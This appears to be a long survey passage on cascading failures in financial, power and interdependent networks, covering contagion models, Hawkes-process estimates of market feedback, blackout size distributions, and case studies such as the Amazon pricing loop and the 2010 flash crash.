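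The channels can also reinforce one another. Jackson and Pernoud describe two banks that own similar assets, one of which has lent to the other. A fall in asset prices weakens both. The borrower sells assets, which lowers prices again and weakens the lender further. If the borrower then defaults, the lender may fail too, although it could have survived any one of these losses. Measuring each channel separately and adding up the results would miss this interaction.

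Real data are scarce because loans between banks are usually confidential. Ferracci and Cimini (2021), in *Systemic risk in empirical interbank networks*, used records from 2005 to 2012 from e-MID, an Italian trading platform for such loans. They compared the actual network with random ones in which every bank kept its number of partners and its total lending and borrowing. In most years the overall risk was about the same, so the particular pattern of links made little difference. This finding is narrower than Glasserman and Young's, because the random networks have links too. Ferracci and Cimini had to estimate each bank's capital because the platform's records are anonymous.

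The claim that defaults alone add little seems right for ordinary shocks, but links between banks can add more because they also transmit markdowns and runs.

### Giving way when enough neighbours have

A trader who sees one colleague sell may do nothing, but may sell too after seeing several do so. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, turned this into a rule. An agent switches permanently from "off" to "on" if at least a certain fraction of its neighbours (the agents whose actions it can observe) are on.

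Suppose an agent tips when at least 18% of its neighbours are active. One active neighbour is then enough to tip an agent with five neighbours (20%), but not an agent with six (about 17%). Watts calls an agent "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can tip it. A small disturbance can start a very large cascade only if the vulnerable agents are linked to one another in a large cluster.

Watts's condition for this amounts to a branching ratio above 1:

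n = Σ k(k − 1)pₖ / z

where pₖ is the share of agents with k neighbours, z is the average number of neighbours, and the sum covers only vulnerable agents. The factor k is there because a well-connected agent is easier to reach, and k − 1 is the number of links along which it can pass the disturbance on. For a large random network with a threshold of 18%, the formula gives these values:

| Average number of neighbours | Branching ratio n |
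|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

Large cascades are therefore possible only when agents have between about 1 and 5.8 neighbours on average. The network is in fragments if they have fewer, and if they have more, most agents have so many neighbours that one failure among them makes no difference.

At the upper edge of the window, nearly all disturbances die out at once, but a small cluster of vulnerable agents remains. If a disturbance reaches and fills that cluster, even the stable agents then have several active neighbours, and they switch as well. Watts simulated 1,000 disturbances in networks of 1,000 agents with 6.14 neighbours on average (the edge is slightly higher in a network this small). Only one grew large, and it took over essentially the whole system, though nothing would have distinguished it from the others beforehand.

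Watts also found that the window gets wider if agents have different thresholds, because some agents then tip easily while still having many links. Variety in the number of neighbours narrows it, because the agents that tip easily tend to have few neighbours and can't pass much on. But this variety also makes the network more sensitive to a disturbance that starts at its best-connected members.

### Load that shifts to the survivors

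Three servers share a stream of work equally. Each carries 100 units and can handle 120. If one breaks down, the other two have to carry 150 each, and they break down too. If there were ten such servers and one broke down, the other nine would survive, because the load on each would rise only to 111. But if each of the ten could handle only 110, one breakdown would bring them all down.

Motter and Lai studied this rule on large networks in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of such paths that run through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, so α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. When a node fails, traffic moves to the new shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats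 until no remaining node's load exceeds its capacity.

They tried it on simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. With 20% spare capacity, removing a single heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with 100% spare capacity, the largest connected part of the network shrank by more than a fifth. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carry little traffic. When every node had exactly three links, there was no cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity. As in Watts's model, a network can be robust yet fragile, but here the weak points are easier to find in advance because they are the busiest nodes.

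Load from a failed part can shift to distant parts of the network, not only to its neighbours. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies a version of the model to the British high-voltage grid, and its example shows overloads far from the line that failed. Predicting where overloads will appear is hard, and *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) still describes a full mathematical account as a challenge.

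Motter and Lai also ran their model on a map of the power grid of the western United States. Removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even with 100% spare capacity. Power engineers object that purely topological models, which use little more than a map of the links, identify the wrong lines as vulnerable. Electricity divides among all available paths, and more flows where the impedance (the opposition to the current) is lower. If two lines connect the same two places and one has twice the impedance of the other, the higher-impedance line still carries a third of the power, but a shortest-path model may treat it as idle. Power also flows from generators to customers, not between every pair of points on the map.

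This is a strong objection to using the model to decide which lines to reinforce. It is weaker for data traffic or delivery vehicles, which do tend to take short routes. The general mechanism still holds, since the remaining lines on a real grid also have to carry the load of a failed line.

### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two such networks, pairing each power station with one computer so that each depends on the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

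Suppose some power stations fail at random. The computers that depend on them stop, which cuts other computers off from the main body of their network. Those computers stop too, and so do the power stations that depend on them. Failures pass back and forth until no more stations or computers are cut off.

A random network with an average of four links per node keeps a large connected cluster until about 75% of its nodes have failed at random. For two such networks that depend on each other, the limit is about 39%. The single network's cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, but in the pair, about 31% of the nodes still work just before the limit and none just after it. Close to the limit, the cascade of failures goes through many rounds, which could give operators some time to react.

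Highly connected nodes protect a single network against random failures, but they help less in a pair of networks that depend on each other. A hub with hundreds of links stops working if the one node it depends on in the other network is poorly connected and gets cut off. For the same average number of links per node, pairs of networks are therefore more vulnerable if their links are unevenly distributed.

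The model makes the harsh assumption that nothing can substitute for a failed component. A computer with a battery or a power station with manual controls would interrupt the cascade, so the 39% figure applies to systems without any backup.

### Which rule fits which agents

For software agents that exchange messages, which rule fits depends on how the agents use those messages. If an agent acts on any single message, an error can spread from agent to agent like an infection, and more links raise the branching ratio. If an agent compares messages from several others and acts only when a large enough share of them agree, Watts's rule fits better. More links can then protect the agent, though a rare cascade may still spread through the whole network.

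Agents that buy on credit or promise deliveries to one another resemble Eisenberg and Noe's banks. An agent that receives half of its parts can deliver only part of its own orders. But when agents trade on an open market, they affect one another mainly through the price, so the loop of losses and forced sales describes them better than a network of debts.

Load redistribution models fit agents that share physical or computing work, such as delivery robots, servers and programs that manage power lines, as long as the model moves load the way the real system does. Interdependent network models are relevant if agents run on a cloud service that relies on agents to keep it working. If the service doesn't rely on agents, an outage that stops all of them is a common-mode failure, and failures don't pass back and forth between the agents and the service.

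All these models leave out adaptation. Watts's agents never switch back, and Motter and Lai's failed nodes never return, whereas a program can often restart within seconds. Sasidevan and Bertschinger doubt that banks would stay passive if they knew a borrower might default. Ferracci and Cimini's data support that doubt. In 2009, after Lehman's collapse, the actual network was less risky than the random ones, which they attribute to banks choosing borrowers more carefully. In 2012 it was riskier, probably because cheap long-term loans from the European Central Bank had made banks less cautious.

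Caution can also do damage. A lender that withdraws protects itself from a default but may leave the borrower short of cash, which is how funding runs begin. Jackson and Pernoud point out that a run can start without an initial loss, since lenders may withdraw only because they expect others to. Similarly, agents that drop a slow or unreliable partner stop its errors from reaching them, but they may overload the replacement if they all turn to the same one.

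## Statistical records: were large price moves and blackouts caused from inside?

Models of fire sales and cascades show how a system can amplify a disturbance, but not how often real markets and power grids do so. Exchanges have stored the time of every price change for decades, and researchers have long lists of blackouts. These records give the time and size of each event but not its cause, which researchers have tried to infer from how events cluster in time, from news reports, and from the distribution of event sizes.

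### Finding feedback in a list of times

The Hawkes process, in which each event makes more events likelier for a while, has the formula

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where λ(t) is the expected number of events per second at time t, and the sum covers every earlier event, at times t₁, t₂ and so on. The background rate μ stands for events that come from outside. The function φ, the kernel, is the amount that one event adds to the rate after a given delay.

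An extra rate multiplied by the time it lasts gives a number of extra events, so the branching ratio n is the area under the kernel:

n = ∫₀^∞ φ(τ) dτ

Suppose each price change immediately adds 0.07 changes per second to the rate, and this increase decays exponentially with a time constant of 10 seconds. The area under the decay curve is 0.07 × 10, so n is 0.7. If outside news causes 0.3 changes per second, the total rate settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.7) = 1 change per second, and seven in ten changes have an internal cause.

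Researchers estimate n from a record of events by finding the μ and kernel that make the recorded times most probable. The record doesn't label events as internal or external, so the estimate depends entirely on how much they bunch together in time. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the estimate is near 0, and it rises as they bunch more. But events can bunch for reasons other than feedback, and most disputes about n concern those reasons.

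### A market that seemed to react more and more to itself

The investor George Soros used the word reflexivity for a market's tendency to respond to its own movements. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure it in the E-mini S&P 500, a heavily traded futures contract on an index of large American companies. Their events were 24 million changes in the mid-price, the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, from January 1998 to August 2010. They fitted the model to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes.

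Until mid-2000, n was about 0.3. It rose to 0.6 by 2002 and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, so the share of price changes that the model traced to outside information fell from about 70% to under 30%. Filimonov and Sornette linked the rise in n to computer trading. High-frequency trading, its fastest form, made up less than 10% of share orders in the early 2000s and, by two industry estimates, more than 60% of American trading in 2009.

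They also checked whether n simply measured how busy the market was. They kept the number of price changes on each day but placed the changes at random times within the day. The estimate of n dropped far below the original, so busy trading alone could not explain the result.

Two similar price falls in spring 2010 gave a further test of the estimate. On 27 April, when a rating agency downgraded Greek debt, n stayed within its normal range. In the flash crash of 6 May, it rose from 0.72 to 0.95. The comparison covers only two days, but the first fall had a known outside cause, and the normal value of n that day is consistent with that.

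An internal share of 70% refers to the number of price changes, not how far the price moved, because the model counts each change as one event regardless of size. The share can also include changes that were not reactions to other traders. Large investors usually split an order into small pieces. If a fund sells 10,000 contracts in a hundred batches, the resulting price changes bunch together, and the model treats most of them as reactions. Filimonov and Sornette count order splitting among the internal mechanisms, but nobody in this example has reacted to anybody else, so n can overstate the amplification that comes from members responding to one another.

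### Faster feedback or stronger feedback?

An exponential kernel has a single typical delay, but traders react after anything from a few milliseconds to several days. A kernel that falls as a power of the delay describes this better. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted such a kernel to the same futures contract over two-month periods. They found n close to 1, the value at which physicists call a system critical, in every period from 1998 to 2011, with no upward trend.

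Hardiman and colleagues attributed the disagreement to faster trading. In 1998, much of the reaction to a price change came more than half an hour later, outside the windows that Filimonov and Sornette used. As computers made trading faster, more of the same reaction fell inside the window, so the estimate of n rose even though the feedback was no stronger. To test this, Hardiman and colleagues simulated records in which n was always 1 and only the shortest reaction time changed, falling as it had in the real market. When they applied the earlier method to these records, it gave values of n that were below 1 and rose over the years, much like the published ones.

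Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, offered a shortcut that needs no kernel. Divide the record into windows of equal length, count the events in each, and compute

n ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of the counts)

For independent events at a steady rate, the variance equals the mean and n is 0. If the mean is 100 and the variance is 400, n is 0.5. The formula roughly reproduced the 2012 results with windows of 10 to 30 seconds, but the estimate approached 1 with longer windows. When Hardiman and Bouchaud halved the window every 18 months, to keep pace with faster computers, the rise in n since 1998 disappeared.

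Other evidence also suggests that computers changed the market's speed more than its stability. Bouchaud and Challet (2016) report in *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* that extreme daily price jumps, measured against each share's usual volatility, have not become more frequent since 1991. They also note that the crash of 28 May 1962 was about as severe as the flash crash of 2010 and involved only human traders. However, the frequency of jumps is not a measure of n.

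The value n = 1 is harder to accept. If the average rate of events is steady, n = 1 requires μ to be zero, which rules out outside events. Hardiman and colleagues suggest reading the result as n slightly below 1. That is still a strong claim, because at n = 0.99 each outside event accounts for a hundred events on average, compared with five at n = 0.8.

### Calm days, busy days and false feedback

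Imagine a market without any feedback. On calm days it has 10 price changes a minute and on busy days 30, and each change is independent of the others. Half of the days are calm. Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula then gives these results:

| Window | Mean count | Variance | Estimated n | True n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 | 120 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 10,200 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 100 minutes | 2,000 | 1,002,000 | 0.96 | 0 |

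The variance comes almost entirely from the difference between calm and busy days, which the formula counts as feedback. The estimate also approaches 1 as the window grows, as it did in the real data. Hardiman and Bouchaud acknowledge that they attribute slow variation in the event rate to the Hawkes process itself. They add that their conclusion holds only if that process describes the market exactly.

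Filimonov and Sornette had made this objection in 2013, in their paper on apparent criticality. They constructed an artificial record for 1998 to 2012 in which the number of price changes on each day matched the real market, but the changes within a day were independent, so the true n was 0. Fits over two-month periods gave estimates around 1 for almost all 14 years. The estimates were still above 0.8 when they left out days with unusually short trading hours. When they joined two stretches that both had n = 0.5, a 40% difference in background rate was enough to raise the estimate to 0.9. The usual test of how well the model fits did not detect the error.

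In a real example from 18 September 2007, the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75% when investors had expected 5%, and trading surged at about two in the afternoon. The cause was plainly external, but a method like Hardiman and colleagues', which assumes the same pattern of outside news every day, counts much of the surge as feedback.

Imprecise timestamps can also distort the estimate. Exchanges send out price changes in packets, which in the early 2000s were often about a second apart. An analyst who spreads the contents of each packet over a single millisecond creates tight bunches that never existed. In one simulation by Filimonov and Sornette, this alone raised the estimate from 0 to 0.86.

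For March and April 2001, fitting the same model to the same data gave an n of either 0.08 or 1.11, depending on where the search for the best fit began. Filimonov and Sornette preferred 0.08 because it fitted better overall. Hardiman and Bouchaud replied that it fitted better only because it described the false bunches inside the packets, and that the other solution was closer to what traders had done. Each side may be right about the other's error. An estimate that depends so heavily on the starting point of the search is a poor guide to how near a market is to the threshold.

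An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by letting the background rate follow every rise and fall in activity. The model then counts feedback as outside influence, and the estimate of n falls towards 0. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how quickly the analyst assumes outside influences can change.

Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, chose how flexible to make the background rate using a statistical criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises each additional degree of flexibility. With this correction, they strongly rejected n = 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, studied S&P futures and the euro–dollar exchange rate. Their estimates of n depended little on window length and were usually well below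 1. Holding the background rate constant made little difference for windows of up to two hours, but it could raise the estimate by as much as 0.3 for windows of several days. They rejected n = 1 even for months-long records.

In *The Excess Volatility Puzzle Explained by Financial Noise Amplification from Endogenous Feedbacks*, Sornette and Wehrli (2021) estimated n at about 0.6 for the euro–dollar rate in 2016 and 0.8 for S&P futures in 2019. Their method identified Britain's vote to leave the European Union as an external shock, as it should. On 24 June 2016, the day after the vote, the external part of the exchange rate's volatility rose from about 5% to about 25% a year, while the internal share hardly changed.

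They also argue that feedback explains why share prices move more than company dividends seem to justify. With n = 0.8, feedback multiplies the variance of price movements by five, and therefore volatility, the square root of variance, by only about 2.2. The factor of five is close to Robert Shiller's estimate that prices are five to thirteen times too volatile, but the match is weaker than it looks because Shiller compared standard deviations, so the relevant factor is 2.2.

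The case against n = 1 now seems stronger than the case for it, because calm and busy days differ and the later studies correct for this. The case would be more convincing if it came from a wider group, since Sornette is an author of all the rejections as well as of the 2012 estimate. The main advocates of n near 1 also worked at a single investment firm, Capital Fund Management. The rise from 0.3 to above 0.7 is harder to judge. Mixing calm and busy days should have had little effect in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, but simulations by Hardiman and colleagues show that faster reactions could have produced the rise without any increase in total feedback.

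### Matching price jumps with the news

Another way to look for outside causes is to check the news. In 1989 the economists David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that many of the largest daily moves in American share prices happened on days when they could identify no major news. Later researchers repeated the study with minute-by-minute data.

In *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021), Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen studied 300 shares on the New York Stock Exchange from 2015 through 2019. They defined a jump as a one-minute price change more than about 4.4 times the typical size for that share and time of day. They found 258,671 jumps and, because one jump often leads to others, grouped those close together into 197,197 clusters.

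They then removed clusters that overlapped with jumps in more than 30 other shares, since these probably reflected economic or political news. They also removed clusters in the same share that were within 100 minutes of each other, which left 106,680. A cluster counted as news-related if it began between one minute before and four minutes after the start of a burst of Bloomberg headlines naming the company. Only 1,073 clusters, or 1%, met this criterion.

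Volatility also behaved differently around the two kinds of jump. It hardly changed before news jumps, but began to rise up to 75 minutes before the others. Afterwards, the excess volatility faded roughly as a power of time, with an exponent of 0.68 for news jumps and 0.40 for the others. This means that each time the time since the jump grew tenfold, the excess fell to about 21% of its earlier level after a news jump and about 40% after the others. Two hours after a news jump, volatility was lower than it had been two hours before, perhaps because the news had resolved some uncertainty.

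A Hawkes process can produce both shapes. A news shock starts a chain of reactions without a build-up. A jump without news usually comes after many smaller events have raised activity, and reactions to those events continue after the jump, so the market takes longer to calm down. If n is close to 1 and the kernel falls as 1/τ^(1+θ), the exponents should be 1 − θ after news and 1 − 2θ after other jumps. With θ = 0.3, these are 0.7 and 0.4, very close to the observed values. Researchers had already found the same pattern, with the same θ, in Amazon book sales and YouTube video views.

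The simple theory fits the data well, but not completely. For jumps without news, it predicts that the build-up mirrors the decline, but the build-up in the data was clearly weaker. Marcaccioli and colleagues suggest that past price trends may also feed back into trading, or that some of these jumps had outside causes missing from their news database. The prediction also requires n near 1, which Wehrli and colleagues dispute. Marcaccioli and colleagues are aware of this dispute and use the formula mainly as a convenient description of the curves.

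The difference in shape is clear on average but less clear for a single jump. Given one jump of each kind, a statistical model using only the shape gave the news jump the higher news score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Marcaccioli and colleagues tested only clusters of at least two jumps, and only those whose shape they could fit reasonably well.

### How much news could the researchers have missed?

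The 1% figure covers only isolated jumps in single shares during the trading day, so it doesn't show that 99% of large price moves come from inside the market. Marcaccioli and colleagues left out overnight changes and the first 15 minutes of trading. Most major company news comes out when the exchange is closed, and much of its effect on the price appears at the next opening. They also removed market-wide events, which include the most obvious responses to outside news. The same filter removes any jump that spreads from share to share across the whole market, so it could bias the result either way.

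Missing headlines are unlikely to overturn the finding for those jumps. If half of the clusters had followed company news, the database would have had to miss 98% of those cases, which is hard to believe of published news about large companies. But many triggers never become news. A fund may have to sell because a client has withdrawn money, or a trader may type an extra zero. Such triggers can cause a jump without any feedback. The gradual build-up of volatility is therefore better evidence of feedback than the lack of news, although rumours and leaks could also cause a build-up.

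Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Riding Wavelets*, sorted jumps without using news. They compared the data with wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns, at several time scales to measure how activity before each jump differed from activity after it. They applied this method to 37,452 jumps in 301 American shares between 2015 and 2022 and identified the main differences between jumps without choosing them in advance. The most important was again the balance of activity before and after the jump.

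Only about 4.3% of these jumps came within three minutes of a relevant news item, but about half had the shape that earlier work associated with outside shocks, with most of the activity coming after the jump. Aubrun and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2021 study mainly to their keeping jumps that involved a whole industry, which made up 24% of the total. Some of these followed news that a search for company names would miss. At 14:13 on 24 September 2019, for example, 248 shares jumped in the same minute because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had announced a formal impeachment inquiry into President Trump.

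Another, unexpected group of jumps was "anticipatory", with most of the activity coming before the jump. These could be internal jumps that traders quickly recognise as groundless, or they could be external, responding to scheduled announcements that turn out to contain nothing important. The pattern of activity over time is the same in both cases.

Nearly half of the jumps happened in the same minute as a jump in at least one other share. Aubrun and colleagues think many of these joint jumps spread by contagion. One share jumps for internal reasons, and traders in other shares treat the jump as news. The prices of those other shares then move abruptly, as they would after an outside shock, even though the shock came from another share in the same market.

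Two observations support this idea. In many large joint jumps, the shares moved differently before and after the common minute, which would be surprising if they had all responded to the same announcement. The number of shares involved also follows the heavy-tailed distribution that a branching process near n = 1 would produce. But the data have only one price per minute, so we can't tell which share moved first, and contagion remains a conjecture. The distribution of sizes is even weaker evidence, because research on blackouts shows how processes without contagion can produce a similar one.

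### Do power grids drive themselves to the edge?

Most blackouts are small, but very large ones are much more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve. The probability that a blackout affects more than x customers is roughly

P(S > x) ≈ C x^(−α)

for large x. Statisticians call this a power law, or a heavy tail. If α is 1.37, for example, blackouts above a size ten times larger are about 23 times rarer. With a bell curve, they would practically never happen.

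Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues, who found this pattern in real blackouts, suggested that grids are in a state of self-organised criticality. The standard illustration is a pile of sand. Falling grains make the pile steeper until it is about to slide, and then avalanches of all sizes keep it near that slope. In a grid, growing demand uses up spare capacity, and blackouts prompt engineers to add capacity. These opposing pressures might keep the grid close to the point where each failure causes, on average, one more. Large blackouts would then result from the grid's own organisation, without needing an unusual trigger.

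Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, think a compromise over cost is the more likely mechanism. Companies spend enough to prevent catastrophic cascades but save money by tolerating smaller ones. They also describe an earlier simulation in which engineers kept upgrading a grid as demand grew. Large blackouts ended up far rarer than a power law would imply, which is a problem for the theory that this process produces the heavy tail.

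Their own simulations show that a grid can also behave differently. They used several model grids, including a simplified version of the one in the western United States, and gave every line enough capacity to survive the loss of any other single line. They then removed two lines at random. Usually no other line became overloaded, but the cascades that did start were often very large, and few were of intermediate size. In the western grid, a typical large cascade took out about 6% of the lines if overloaded lines failed one at a time, and about 40% if they all failed at once.

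In the same grid, something close to a power law appeared when every line had a lot of spare capacity. If lines failed one at a time, this meant capacity about 80% or more above normal load. Kornbluth and colleagues conclude that the overall level of protection and the layout of the network matter most. So a power law does not reliably show that a grid has little spare capacity.

Motter and Lai's shortest-path model gave similar results, so the power engineers' objection to it seems to matter less for the overall distribution of blackout sizes.

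### Big cities, big blackouts

Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, offer a simpler explanation, that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. When enough lines fail, a grid splits into separate islands, and an island that contains a very large city will probably lack the power stations to supply it. The number of people without electricity then depends mainly on the size of that city.

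In their model, each city is one point in the network, and the grid tries to spread power generation evenly over all the points. Suppose one city is so large that the demand of the others hardly matters. If a cascade cuts the large city off from some of the points, the blackout has size

S = λ × (share of points cut off) × (demand of the large city)

where λ measures how heavily operators load the lines, from just above 0 to 1. With six points, two of them cut off, and λ = 0.9, the city loses 30% of its power. If the city were ten times as large, the blackout would be ten times as large too, although the same lines would have failed in the same order. The heavy tail therefore comes from the cities, and the cascade determines only the fraction of demand that goes unmet.

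Data from the United States agree with this, since α is very similar for cities and blackouts. When Nesti and colleagues simulated cities whose sizes had no heavy tail, the heavy tail in blackout sizes disappeared too. The US data fit the simplest version of the critical theory less well. A branching process with n = 1 has an α of 0.5, which would make the average blackout size infinite. Recent estimates that concentrate on the largest blackouts give a finite average, which requires an α above 1.

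They also simulated failures on a model of the German high-voltage grid. When lines were moderately loaded, nearly 98% of blackouts involved only one split of the network. When lines were heavily loaded, 90% still involved only one, and fewer than 4% involved four or more. In a branching process, a large blackout would instead build up from many small steps.

This is a plausible account of the tail, but the German test supports only part of it. The model has fewer than 600 points, too few to produce a power law, and Nesti and colleagues estimate that it would need about 10,000. The two values of α could also be similar by coincidence. The account also doesn't show that blackouts have external causes. In the model, one failed line can still overload others until the grid splits, which is the kind of amplification described in the previous section. We can't tell from the sizes of the blackouts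 how much amplification took place.

### What a heavy tail can show

A heavy-tailed record is a good reason to prepare for an event larger than any so far. It can also rule out particular explanations. For example, the finite average size of blackouts rules out a simple branching process with n = 1. But a heavy-tailed record can't show whether the large events came from inside the system, because heavy tails can come from a branching process near its threshold, from a few very large members, or from a mixture of quiet and turbulent periods.

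The same applies to software agents. If a few agents manage most of the money, the record of losses will have a heavy tail even if no agent's mistake affects another. If a thousand agents start a task on the hour, their actions will bunch together, and a Hawkes model with a constant background rate will show feedback even if the shared timetable is the only cause.

Agents are easier to study than traders and power lines in one respect, because their operators can log which messages and prices each agent read before it acted. An analyst could then trace possible chains of influence directly instead of inferring them from bunching. Even a complete log would leave some doubt, since an agent that read a warning and then sold might have sold anyway. The analyst would have to run the agent again without the warning to find out.

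## Case reports: failures among trading and pricing programs

Statistical records of thousands of events rarely show why any one of them happened, but a case report on a single failure sometimes includes the rules that the programs followed. The clearest case involves two programs and one book.

### A book for $23.7 million

In April 2011 two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each asked more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out both sellers' pricing rules by watching the page (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and a few hours later bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

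Each round of this loop multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, an increase of about 27%. At that rate, a $50 book passes $20 million after ln(400,000)/ln(1.268), or about 54 rounds, which is nearly eight weeks at one round a day. The $50 starting price is an assumption, because the lower price was already $1.73 million when Eisen first saw it.

The loop needed no outside shock, and neither rule would have caused trouble if the other seller's price had been fixed. Given profnath's rule, the price grows without limit if the other seller's markup exceeds about 0.17%.

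The attribution is unusually firm because the rules predict the later prices. When Eisen first looked, bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million. Applying the two rules ten times gives $23.7 million, almost exactly the peak on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's price. The motive for the markup is less certain, but Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order.

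### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by formula had unprecedented losses. Such a fund buys the shares its formula ranks highest and sells short those it ranks lowest, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market then has little effect on the fund.

If one such fund has to close its positions quickly, funds with similar formulas lose on both their long and short positions and may have to close them too, much as happened among LTCM and its imitators in 1998. A share index may hardly move, because the high-ranked shares fall while the low-ranked ones rise.

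Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that something like this happened. They thought the most likely trigger was a forced sale by a firm with several strategies, perhaps after a margin call. If so, the original loss may have come from outside this group of funds. The rest of the explanation does not depend on news about the companies whose shares moved.

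In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs that funds had been reducing such positions since July. Their simulations pointed to two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and another from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which earns money by buying from hurried sellers and selling to hurried buyers. It lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after. They concluded that firms that normally trade this way withdrew their money starting on 8 August.

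The profits afterwards suggest that the dislocation ended when those firms returned. The funds apparently kept reducing their positions until the end of 2007 without another such week, so the lack of buyers may have mattered as much as the selling.

This attribution is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Khandani and Lo reconstructed the funds' behaviour from simulated portfolios and called their explanation a hypothesis. They didn't identify the first seller or estimate how much the later sales added to the losses.

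### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is much better documented. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings that September in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

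*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length an account in which a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. in New York to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Prices were already volatile that day, and buyers were scarce. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

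Tying sales to volume can create a feedback loop. If fast traders buy a contract and quickly pass it on to one another, volume rises and the program sells more. If each contract sold led to ten contracts of trading in all, the 9% rule would add 0.9 new sales for each sale, a loop gain of 0.9. At about eleven contracts, the gain would reach 1. These numbers are illustrative, but the traders did pass contracts around quickly. In about 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings.

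Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade, with account numbers, to study the 16 most active fast traders. These accounts did 29% of the day's trading but never held more than about 4,000 contracts. While prices fell, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, far more than the fast traders would hold. Just before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped sharply again.

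Kirilenko and colleagues also examined how second-by-second changes in the fast traders' holdings related to changes in prices. They found no significant difference in this relationship between the period when prices fell and the three previous days. This is evidence against the idea that the fast traders switched to some unusual, destructive behaviour. They may still have amplified the crash, since behaviour that does little harm on quiet days can do much more when a very large order arrives. The regulators' report is not independent of this study, because it drew on an early version of it.

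Kyle and Obizhaeva's price-impact formula, the one that attributed half of the 1987 crash to portfolio insurance, predicts that this order by itself would have caused a fall of about 0.6%. The actual fall was about 5%. Taken literally, these figures make nearly nine-tenths of the fall internal. But the formula assumes that sellers trade at a normal pace, and this seller traded unusually fast, so some of the gap reflects the order's speed.

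The timing also suggests that the order's size wasn't enough to cause the crash. The program had sold fewer than half of its contracts when trading paused, and it sold most of the rest while the market was recovering, after others had become more willing to buy.

#### Was it manipulation?

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing (placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them). According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted using a program that repeatedly moved large sell orders to keep their prices just above what buyers would pay. These orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the market and, according to the court order, added to an imbalance that helped drive buyers away.

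In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined all the waiting orders millisecond by millisecond. They found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as Sarao's and later price changes, and judged his spoofing highly unlikely to have caused the crash. The sale of 75,000 contracts in an already nervous market was enough to explain it. They conceded that some trading programs might have reacted to distant orders in ways nobody can now check.

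Aldrich and colleagues have the better case. The court also found that the program's orders were cancelled at 2:40 p.m., a minute or two before the steepest fall began. Sarao's admission establishes what he did, but it doesn't show how other traders' programs responded.

#### Broken links and a five-second pause

Another account focuses on the links between markets. Normally, if E-mini contracts become cheaper than an equivalent fund on a stock exchange, arbitrageurs buy the contracts and sell the fund, which connects a seller in one market with buyers in the other. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, describes work with Bart Yueshen showing that prices for the same assets drifted apart across markets seconds before the crash. A large seller then found buyers only in its own market.

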